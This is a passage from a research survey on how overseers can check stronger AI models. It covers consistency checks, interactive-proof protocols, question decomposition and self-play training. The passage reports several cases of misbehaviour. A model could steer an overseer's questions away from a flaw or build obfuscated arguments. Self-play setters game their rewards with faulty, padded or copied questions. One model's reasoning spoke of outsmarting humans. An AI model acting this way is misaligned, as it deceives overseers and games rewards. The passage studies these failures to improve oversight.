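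Such failures become rarer as a model gets stronger, though slowly. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. An overseer of a very strong model may therefore have to search for questions that expose failures instead of sampling questions at random.

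Later work on forecasting had LLMs do more of the writing. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had GPT-4o turn forecasting questions into sets of logically related questions, and had a model reject sets that did not fit the intended relation. They counted a set as inconsistent if the violation was at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its opposite. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini was inconsistent on 58% of the opposite pairs based on questions from forecasting sites. Newer models do better on simple checks, with *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reporting excellent scores for most models on two of them.

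The related questions need a validator too. For example, a setter might ask whether more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and then whether fewer than half will be. The answer to both is no if exactly half are women, so a good forecaster could give probabilities that add up to less than 1. A check that treats the two questions as opposites would wrongly count this as an error.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

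A mistake that affects all the answers in the same way can leave them consistent. Suppose a solver integrates $x$ as $x^2$ instead of $x^2/2$. It gives 1 for the integral from 0 to 1, 3 for the integral from 1 to 2, and 4 for the integral from 0 to 2. The first two add up to the third, but every answer is twice the correct value. According to Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster can also pass three of their ten checks, including the one for opposites, without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question.

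Agreement between models has the same weakness. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses contradictions between LLM judges to raise an alarm when the right answers are unknown, but notes that logical consistency cannot show that judges who agree are correct.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For opposite pairs, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the choice of check matters a lot. Part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations also concern a model's average accuracy, so they give an overseer little help in judging a single answer.

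Making a model more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one consistency check, the forecasts improved on that check but did not reliably become more accurate or improve on other checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced its violations on most checks but increased its violations on opposite pairs by 46%.

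The most recent experiment shows that it matters how contradictions are removed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write questions related to each forecasting question and GPT-5.1 to answer them with web searches. An LLM without special training removed every contradiction from the forecasts but increased their error by 4%. A model trained for the task removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and reduced the error by 9.3%. However, its training also rewarded accuracy on past questions with known outcomes, so the gain did not come from consistency alone. Overseers often lack such outcomes for the answers they most need to check.

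### Checks with a known chance of exposing an error

A passed consistency check is hard to interpret because the overseer usually doesn't know how often a wrong answer would pass it. In the conference schedule example, by contrast, a randomly chosen requirement has a known chance of exposing a conflict. Zhang and colleagues extend this to a whole dialogue between a person and an LLM. They build on interactive proofs, a theory from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Their protocol works as follows:

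1. The overseer fixes the claim, any records it depends on, the highest acceptable probability $\delta$ of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds. The model gives its initial answer.
2. In each round, the overseer chooses a question, the model supplies the requested details, and the overseer carries out a prescribed check on them.
3. If the check fails, the overseer rejects the claim. If it passes, the overseer multiplies an evidence value, which starts at 1, by $1/q$. Here $q$ is an upper limit on the probability that the check passes a false claim.
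4. The overseer accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches $1/\delta$, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The overseer can also ask for clarification, but this uses up a round and adds no evidence.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a check for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a model claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

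The last entry should be 3. The overseer can check the product without multiplying the matrices by picking a random vector of zeros and ones and multiplying each side by it. The vector (1, 1) gives (3, 7) on the left and (3, 9) on the right, which exposes the error. The vector (1, 0) gives (2, 4) on both sides, so it does not expose the error. Here, two of the four possible vectors expose the error, and for any wrong product at least half of them do. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the full multiplication.

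Each check therefore passes a false claim at most half the time. If this holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, a false claim passes ten checks with a probability of at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024},$$

which is less than 0.1%. Ten passes also raise the evidence value to 1,024, just above the 1,000 that the overseer needs when $\delta$ is 0.1%. Neither a person nor an LLM has to think up these questions, because random draws produce them.

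The limit of one half has to hold after every possible dialogue, not just on average. Suppose the overseer draws one vector and reuses it for all ten checks. Each check alone passes a false claim at most half the time, but a false product that passes the first check also passes the other nine, so the chance of passing all ten can be as high as 50%. The model also has to commit to its product before it has any information about the vectors. If it could predict that the next vector would be (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column, where that vector misses them. As long as the limit holds after every dialogue, the rounds do not need to be independent, and the model can adapt its answers in any way.

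Human mistakes weaken the evidence. If the overseer carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least $c$, the limit rises from $q$ to

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q),$$

which allows for every botched check passing. With $c = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the limit is 0.55, and the overseer needs twelve passes instead of ten to get below 0.1%.

Extra checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. In the worst case, the overseer rejects a true claim after any botched check or inadequate answer from the model. Even if the model always answers well, twelve checks at $c = 0.9$ guarantee only a 28% chance of accepting a true claim. At $c = 0.99$, eleven checks are enough and guarantee a 90% chance. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out such checks this reliably.

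### What happens if the model steers the questions

An overseer will naturally follow up on what the model says, which lets the model influence the next question. It could draw attention to the sound parts of its argument and away from the flaw. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a person played the model's part and argued for one answer while a judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors arose because that person obscured the relevant evidence.

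The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to mix follow-up questions with random ones. Before each round, the overseer fixes the probability $\lambda$ of asking a random question, which exposes a false claim with a probability of at least $\rho$. Even if the follow-up questions never expose anything, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$q = 1 - \lambda\rho.$$

If half of the rounds use Freivalds' check, $q$ is 0.75. Ten passes would limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5.6%, and the overseer would need 25 passes to get the limit below 0.1%. If the model chose all the questions, $\lambda$ would be zero and passing them would not lower the limit at all.

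Random questions are also inefficient when an error affects only a small part of the answer. If a schedule with 100 requirements has a single conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an overseer who performs 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to keep the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. A proof with one wrong step in 100 is more like the schedule than the matrix product, where at least half of the random vectors expose any error.

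The same paper reports simulations in which an LLM made up its own questions, with no prescribed checks and no known error limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance there was not evidence that an answer was correct.

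### Breaking a question into subquestions

Another way to test an answer is to build an independent one from parts that are easier to get right. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which uses this idea to train models on tasks that people cannot judge. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The process repeats with copies of the improved model, so the person can tackle harder questions.

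Christiano and colleagues tested five toy tasks in which a hand-written algorithm, instead of a person or an LLM, produced the subquestions. In one task, they gave a model a table that sends each of 64 items to another item. The algorithm split the question of where an item ends up after 20 moves into two subquestions, first where the item ends up after 10 moves and then where 10 more moves lead from there.

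The model learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. The algorithm had to demonstrate how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show whether people can split up real tasks. The algorithm also split every question correctly, so the experiments did not test the effect of bad subquestions.

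### When errors in the parts spoil the whole

In the table task, both sub-answers must be right. If each is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the combined answer is right about 98% of the time. If the model learned to answer at exactly that accuracy and the process repeated, accuracy would fall to 72% after five doublings. Christiano and colleagues report smaller losses, with accuracy only slightly lower at each further level, on tasks where the model answered the simpler questions almost perfectly.

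Errors matter less in some tasks than in others. Christiano and colleagues describe how a person might compare two designs for a transit system using subquestions about usefulness, cost, risks and so on. A moderate error in one cost estimate might not change which design seems better, but a single wrong step in a proof can invalidate the whole proof.

When people check a long proof step by step, their mistakes add up. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and a checker wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps and catches 80% of invalid ones. If the overseer accepts the proof only when every step passes, they will accept just 36% of valid proofs and 7% of proofs with one invalid step. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was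 unreliable.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest model makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. An overseer who checked only a few steps would probably miss the flaw, even if they could judge each step correctly.

When a task has no definite answer, some parts of it may be nearly as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Misjudging this could invalidate any overall assessment that relies on the experiment. The paper argues that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the main task, but says it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

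*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested subquestions written by an LLM. GPT-5 mini split each question into subtasks and answered them. It flagged the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, a person answered those, and GPT-5 mini then combined all the answers. The method raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that require looking up facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are imprecise because they come from a small set of questions on which GPT-5 mini was unsure.

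On three datasets about detecting deception, the method produced no gain. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, people could have answered every subtask correctly without getting closer to the answer. An overseer who lets a model write the subquestions also has to check that answering them would settle the original question.

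## Training on questions whose answers a program can check

An overseer can read a model's subquestions when there are only a few. In self-play, one model or copies of it write problems and learn to solve them. A single training run can produce millions of answers, and people read almost none of the questions. A program that checks every answer can replace part of the human supervision.

### The self-play loop

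Most self-play systems for reasoning repeat these steps:

1. The setter writes a batch of questions, usually after seeing a few examples.
2. A program discards questions that it cannot run or verify. In some systems it also computes the answer key.
3. The solver answers each remaining question several times and learns from the program's scores, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
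4. Training also makes the setter more likely to write questions like those that earned a high reward, which usually depends on the solver's pass rate.

As the solver improves, questions that once earned a high reward become too easy to earn one, so the setter has to write harder ones.

The idea is older than today's LLMs. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) imagined two theorem-proving programs competing to prove the most theorems from a fixed collection. If the collection held 100 theorems with known proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, the programs would improve until they could prove all 100. They would then stop improving, because no small change would bring them measurably closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture. The paper therefore proposed treating finding proofs and writing new conjectures as one problem.

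Self-play is attractive for oversight because the overseer doesn't have to write or answer the questions. But the model that writes them will learn to produce any kind of question that earns a reward, whether or not it is useful.

### Questions about short programs

Zhao and colleagues designed Absolute Zero to train a model without any human-written questions. One model is both setter and solver, and every question concerns a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might return the sum of the two smallest numbers in a list, so that the input [5, 2, 9] gives 7. The system uses three kinds of task:

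- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. The checker runs the program on the solver's answer, so [3, 4] is as good as [5, 2, 9].
- **Induction:** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a message from the setter, and writes a program that fits them. The checker also runs this program on inputs that the solver has not seen, so memorising the examples is not enough.

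Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Python validated the programs and checked the answers. It rejected programs that crashed, used certain risky packages or gave different outputs when run twice.

These checks leave some gaps. A program that returns heads or tails at random gives the same output twice half the time, so it can pass with a random answer key. Zhao and colleagues also put no restrictions on the setter's message in induction tasks. If the message and the examples fit several programs, the checker can reject a reasonable answer.

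If $p$ is the solver's pass rate on a question, the setter's reward for a valid question is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1,\\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a question the solver gets right once receives a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right four times receives 0.5. A question the solver never gets right receives no reward, which rules out many broken questions but also sound ones that are still too hard for the solver. The coin-toss question could still receive about 0.5, since the solver would match the answer key about half the time.

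*What the training achieved*

Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming, from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. The model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all the training questions were about code. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems but started from a different version of Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored higher on mathematics, at 41.6%.

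Larger models gained more. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on existing mathematics problems.

Some of these gains may come from drawing out abilities the models already had. Zhao and colleagues' self-play training raised the overall average of the general version of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8% to 46.8%. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 46.7%. Self-play needed no human-written questions, but it only matched conventional training on this model.

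Training the setter to write harder questions contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on solving, its overall average was 45.4%, 1.4 points lower than when they trained it on both tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a different selection of tests. Training only the solver raised the average from 46.6% to 55.0% on coding and from 40.5% to 48.0% on mathematics. When the setter was trained as well, the averages were 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics. The figures for solver-only training come from one run, so the small differences are uncertain, but most of the improvement clearly came from practising on questions with reliable answer keys.

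*A worrying chain of thought*

Zhao and colleagues also report several concerning passages in the Llama model's reasoning. In one, the model planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function and wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The setter's prompt had asked for a difficult question and called it an IQ test, so the model may only have been exaggerating its instructions. Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that the method still requires oversight. The Python checker would not have caught the passage because it checks only programs and answers, not the reasoning behind them.

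### Why faulty questions earn a high reward

Absolute Zero gives no reward for a question that the solver always fails. Without this rule, a setter rewarded only for the solver's failures has a strong incentive to write faulty questions. Suppose the solver answers a share $p$ of sound questions correctly and never matches the key of a faulty one. A sound question then earns an average of $1-p$, while a faulty one earns 1. If a share $f$ of the setter's questions are faulty, its average reward is

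$$f + (1-f)(1-p) = 1 - p(1-f).$$

When $p$ is 0.7, a setter earns 0.3 if all its questions are sound, 0.65 if half are faulty, and 1 if all are faulty. The incentive to write faulty questions grows as the solver improves, because the setter earns less from sound ones.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a system called VHG that makes the reward depend on a validator. The setter writes a question together with its answer and receives

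$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}] \times (1 - \text{solver accuracy}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{valid}]$ is 1 if the validator accepts the pair and 0 if it does not. With a perfect validator, the average reward becomes $(1-f)(1-p)$, which falls as the setter writes more faulty questions. In the same example, the setter earns 0.3 for writing only sound questions, 0.15 if half are faulty and nothing if all are.

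Unlike Absolute Zero, VHG can reward a valid question that the solver never answers correctly. For integrals, the validator is a computer algebra program, which can confirm the setter's answer even if the solver always fails. By the third round of training, 8.7% of the setter's drafts were valid integrals that the solver failed on every attempt. R-Zero takes its answer keys from majority votes among the solver's answers, so it could not have identified the right answers to these integrals.

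The setter learned to write valid questions before it learned to write hard ones. Most of the rise in the share of valid drafts came in the first 50 training steps, when the solver's pass rate on valid drafts also rose, from 36.2% to 42.0%. Over the next 150 steps, the valid share rose by only ten more points, while the pass rate fell to 17.6%. The reward should produce this order, because it gives no credit for difficulty unless the question is valid.

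### What the validator adds to training

The table compares solvers that all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. The scores are pass@1, the average share of a model's attempts that are correct. The integrals come from the competition part of AntiderivBench, a set of integration problems. The general mathematics score covers eight human-written problem sets.

| Training | Competition integrals | General mathematics |
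|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| R-Zero, best round | 31.9% | 66.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 67.6% |
| VHG, first round | 45.4% | 69.0% |
| VHG, third round | 51.0% | Not run |

On integrals, R-Zero did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning and fell to 30.5% by its third round. This fits the view that self-play with unreliable questions and answer keys can do worse than using no trained question writer.

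VHG's lead partly reflects its extra computing time, which the experiments did not control for. Its three rounds on integrals took about 290 hours on eight GPUs. The first round is a closer comparison, and after it VHG was 4.3 points ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning over all three sets of integrals. The second round added 2.9 points and the third only 0.8. Each round used only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results depend on chance.

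Training on integrals also raised the solver's scores in other subjects, from 62.4% to 68.2% on HumanEval+, a coding test, and from 34.7% to 39.6% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer in the required format rather than from better reasoning, because the tests count malformed answers as wrong and a base model has not learned to follow instructions.

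*When the validator is another model*

No program can check most questions in general mathematics, so VHG used a model judge there, along with simple rules that rejected missing answers and near-copies. The solver's score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but this was only 1.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the judge and the setter contributed little of the gain. The lead was smaller than in algebra, but the judge was not necessarily worse than the algebra program, because the questions and tests also differed.

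A judge protects the reward only as well as it detects faulty questions. Suppose it catches a share $c$ of faulty questions and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of sound ones, and the solver answers a share $p$ of sound ones. A faulty question then earns an average of $1-c$, and a sound one earns $(1-r)(1-p)$. If $c$ is 80% and $r$ is 10%, a faulty question earns 0.2, while a sound one earns 0.27 when $p$ is 70% but only 0.09 when $p$ is 90%. The setter earns more from faulty questions once $p$ exceeds about 78%, unless it can write harder sound questions.

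The catch rate may also fall during training, because training rewards the setter for the faults that the judge misses. An overseer who measured the judge on ordinary faulty questions before training could therefore overestimate how well it will catch faulty questions during training.

Even a perfect validator would not ensure that a question is hard for the right reason. In one of VHG's own examples, the original question concerns a triangle $ABC$ with

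$$\tan\tfrac{B-C}{2}\tan\tfrac{A}{2} = \tfrac{1}{29}, \qquad \tan\tfrac{C-A}{2}\tan\tfrac{B}{2} = \tfrac{1}{27},$$

and asks for $\tan\frac{A-B}{2}\tan\frac{C}{2}$. The setter made a new version by adding that the sides $a$ and $b$, opposite $A$ and $B$, satisfy $a/13 = b/15$. By the law of tangents, the requested product equals

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \frac{13-15}{13+15} = -\frac{1}{14}.$$

The new condition follows from the other two and reveals most of the answer, so the new version is easier than the original for anyone who knows the law of tangents. But the base model failed it in every sampled attempt, so the reward would treat it as a very hard question. A judge has no reason to reject it, since it is valid and has a definite answer.

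*Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses similar safeguards outside mathematics. It trains models on long tasks made up of subtasks, discards any task whose completion it cannot verify, and gives the setter no reward for that task.

### True theorems that teach nothing

Theorem proving in Lean avoids wrong answer keys, because the setter only writes a statement and Lean checks the proof. Self-play can still go wrong, because a statement can be provable but useless. One example is the claim that for every whole number $n$, either $n^2+n$ is even, or $n$ is prime, or $n^3$ is greater than 50. The first part is always true, since $n^2+n = n(n+1)$ and one of two consecutive numbers is even. The other two parts only make the claim longer and might distract the solver.

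STP, an earlier theorem-proving system, used one model to both write and prove conjectures. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), it aimed for conjectures just beyond what the model could currently prove. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around particular topics even when their starting points were diverse, and that its training could become unstable. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that a setter which moves randomly between similar theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, provided the theorems are well connected. They also observe that trained setters tend to write artificially complex theorems of little importance, and propose steering setters towards more diverse theorems.

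*Adding a guide*

Bailey and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with Self-Guided Self-Play. They aimed to prove as many as possible of the 3,323 Lean problems they had assembled. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B served as setter, solver and guide, and training updated only the setter and solver. In each round, the setter received every theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related one for each. The solver then made eight attempts at each theorem, old or new.

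The setter's reward was the product of two scores. The difficulty score was $1-p$, but it was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide's score was

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr).$$

The guide rated relevance to the unproved theorem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy was 1 if the theorem had unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 made the whole score zero.

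Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives the theorem a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The guide's score is 6 and the difficulty score is 0.75, so the reward is their product, 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards in each batch. If the setter added several unrelated "or" clauses that raised the complexity to 3, the reward would be zero, even though Lean could still check every proof.

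Without the guide, over 80% of the setter's theorems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the originals. The setter also produced many more theorems that the solver could learn from, yet the solver proved fewer of the original theorems. With the guide, the length of conclusions and the share that were either-or stayed close to those of the originals.

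The guide improved the questions much more than it improved the solver. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of theorems proved during training and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences of less than 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fit. Most of the drift began after about four million generated outputs, and longer runs might show a larger benefit.

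Showing the setter the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the setter's access to these theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*How far self-play took the solver*

The estimated limit for the full system was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues also found that Self-Guided Self-Play, after eight million outputs, had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had not proved after four million. This comparison favours self-play, because self-play had twice as many outputs and the comparison included only theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have proved some of them too.

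The 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the theorems in 6.3 million outputs than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times as large, did in four attempts at each theorem. The small model used about 1,900 outputs per theorem, including its work on related theorems, and one success at any point was enough to count a theorem as proved. Because the small model had far more attempts, the result does not show that it is the better prover in general, but it does show that a small model with a reliable checker can find proofs that a much larger one missed.

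Self-play also depends on the solver still varying its answers as training goes on. With another common training algorithm, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The setter then earned a reward for almost no theorems, and self-play did no better than that algorithm alone.

An overseer could avoid the setter's drift by not training the setter. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, used a fixed Gemini model to write related problems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a fixed setter worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a trained setter, even one without a guide. The solver soon learned to prove most of the problems the fixed setter could write, so it had less and less to learn from.

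### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

A more direct approach is to reward the setter for questions that help the solver learn. SOAR, a system that *CompassPlay* describes, trains a copy of the solver on each group of generated questions and rewards the setter according to how much the copy improves on a set of reference problems. Twenty steps of a SOAR reimplementation took more computing time than 200 steps of CompassPlay's own method.

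CompassPlay estimates the benefit without the extra training. It calculates how learning from a generated question would change the solver's parameters, and does the same for a reference problem. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With 32 mathematics problems as references, the solver averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics scores varied considerably between runs, so that gain is less certain.

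In Lean, the same reward failed in a new way. The reference was the solver's proof of a theorem that the setter had just seen, and the setter could match it most easily by writing the same theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96% of the setter's eligible theorems were close copies, many of which differed from the originals only in variable names. Lean accepted the copies because they were true and their proofs were correct.

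Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of the same 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 when the reward depended only on difficulty. CompassPlay reached 2,010 proofs with 40% less computing time, but each result comes from a single run.

Self-Guided Self-Play also relied partly on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's criteria during a long trial run, in which they read generated theorems, identified flaws and changed the prompt to penalise them. They expect a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the solver improves. An overseer who knew less mathematics than the solver could still rely on Lean to check the proofs, but would struggle to tell which theorems were worth proving.

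## Training on questions with no outside checker

Programs can check integrals, code and Lean proofs, but not most answers in general mathematics, let alone essays or advice. Self-play on questions that programs can't check has to get its answer keys or scores from a model, which can be wrong.

### Keys from the solver's own votes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model and trained one as the setter and the other as the solver. Each round has four steps:

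1. The setter writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The setter trains for five steps on a reward that depends on how much these answers agree.
2. The trained setter writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the answer key.
3. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the key.
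4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions and their keys.

If $p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the majority, the main part of the setter's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

This is 1 when five answers match, 0.4 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues chose it because, in theory, a solver can learn the most from a question when its scores vary most, which happens at $p = 1/2$.

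The setter could collect this reward by writing one good question repeatedly, so R-Zero subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups questions with similar wording and deducts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25. The total reward cannot fall below zero.

The reward measures how often the solver's answers agree, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Suppose an ambiguous question has two readings and the solver picks each half the time. The setter receives an average reward of about 0.75 for this question, which passes the filter 89% of the time. The filter removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, and Huang and colleagues expect many of those to be ill posed. But it also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, and these are the questions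 whose answer keys are most likely to be correct.

### Gains that did not last

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. Its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3% to 31.2%, although its training prompt specified only mathematics. (These figures come from the paper's tables and do not match the gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points given in its abstract.) With questions from an untrained setter, the mathematics average reached 45.0%, so about a third of the mathematics gain did not depend on training the setter.

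The table shows why training a model on its own votes works at first. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The middle column gives the accuracy of the solver that did the voting.

| Round | Solver's own answers | Majority-vote keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 63.0% |

The vote is right more often than a single answer, so learning to match it moves the solver towards correct answers on average. But the answer keys became less accurate with each round because the setter wrote harder questions. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first-round questions correctly, but only 47% of those from the third round.

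GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these figures are uncertain. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini's answers as the reference instead, the share of correct keys fell from 71.0% to 48.8% over the same three rounds. The decline is steep with either reference, but most of the third round's keys were correct only when judged against GPT-4o's answers.

The solver's mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 46.5% in the fourth round. Smaller models declined earlier, and one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

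Wrong answer keys seem to explain only part of the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect model collapse, in which a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases. When they used a single model to both write and answer the questions, its scores fell after the first round. By the third, only 32.6% of its keys were correct, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

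### Questions that only look different

A loss of variety is hard to detect from R-Zero's own measurements. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero in *R-Diverse*, the repetition penalty fell during training even though the questions became more repetitive.

The penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. It can therefore miss pairs like this one:

- Find the smallest positive integer $n$ such that 3 divides $n$, 4 divides $n+1$ and 5 divides $n+2$.
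- Find the smallest positive integer $n$ such that 3 divides $n$, 5 divides $n+1$ and 7 divides $n+2$.

The two questions have different answers, 3 and 54, but the same method solves both. The setter can also return to a question from an earlier round without penalty. Li and colleagues found three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. The versions differed only in phrases such as "how many ways can you" and "how many ways are there to".

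The share of new questions that GPT-4o labeled as duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. Under its prompt, two questions counted as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and GPT-4o had to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so both percentages are probably too high. The rise is still informative because the rule stayed the same.

R-Diverse compares questions by how a solver would answer them. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model measures how similar the programs are. For example, a puzzle about chicken and rabbit legs and one about car and motorcycle wheels become almost the same program. R-Diverse also stores questions from earlier rounds, penalises the setter for returning to them, and mixes some of them into the solver's training.

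With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base improved for five rounds and reached 52.6% in mathematics. In the comparison run, R-Zero peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, close to its starting score of 42.6%. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base fell much less under R-Zero, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

R-Diverse still takes its answer keys from majority votes, so repetition probably caused much of R-Zero's decline. But more varied questions may also have had more accurate keys. Comparing how accurate the two systems' keys are would help separate these explanations.

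### Rewarding the setter for progress on real problems

SOAR, the compute-intensive method that CompassPlay tries to approximate, rewards the setter only for measured improvement in the solver, which R-Zero does not require. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested SOAR on problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They found 719 such problems in MATH and 1,428 in HARP, a collection of competition problems, and used half of each set for training and half for testing.

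Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on these problems because nearly every answer scores zero. A setter might help by writing easier questions that lead up to them. For example, a model that cannot solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule.

SOAR has one training loop inside another:

- **Inner loop:** A copy of the solver trains for ten steps on 64 generated questions, with the setter's own answers as keys. It then attempts 64 of the real training problems.
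- **Outer loop:** The setter's reward is the copy's accuracy on the real problems minus the accuracy of the solver before those ten steps. The setter then trains on this reward and writes new questions.

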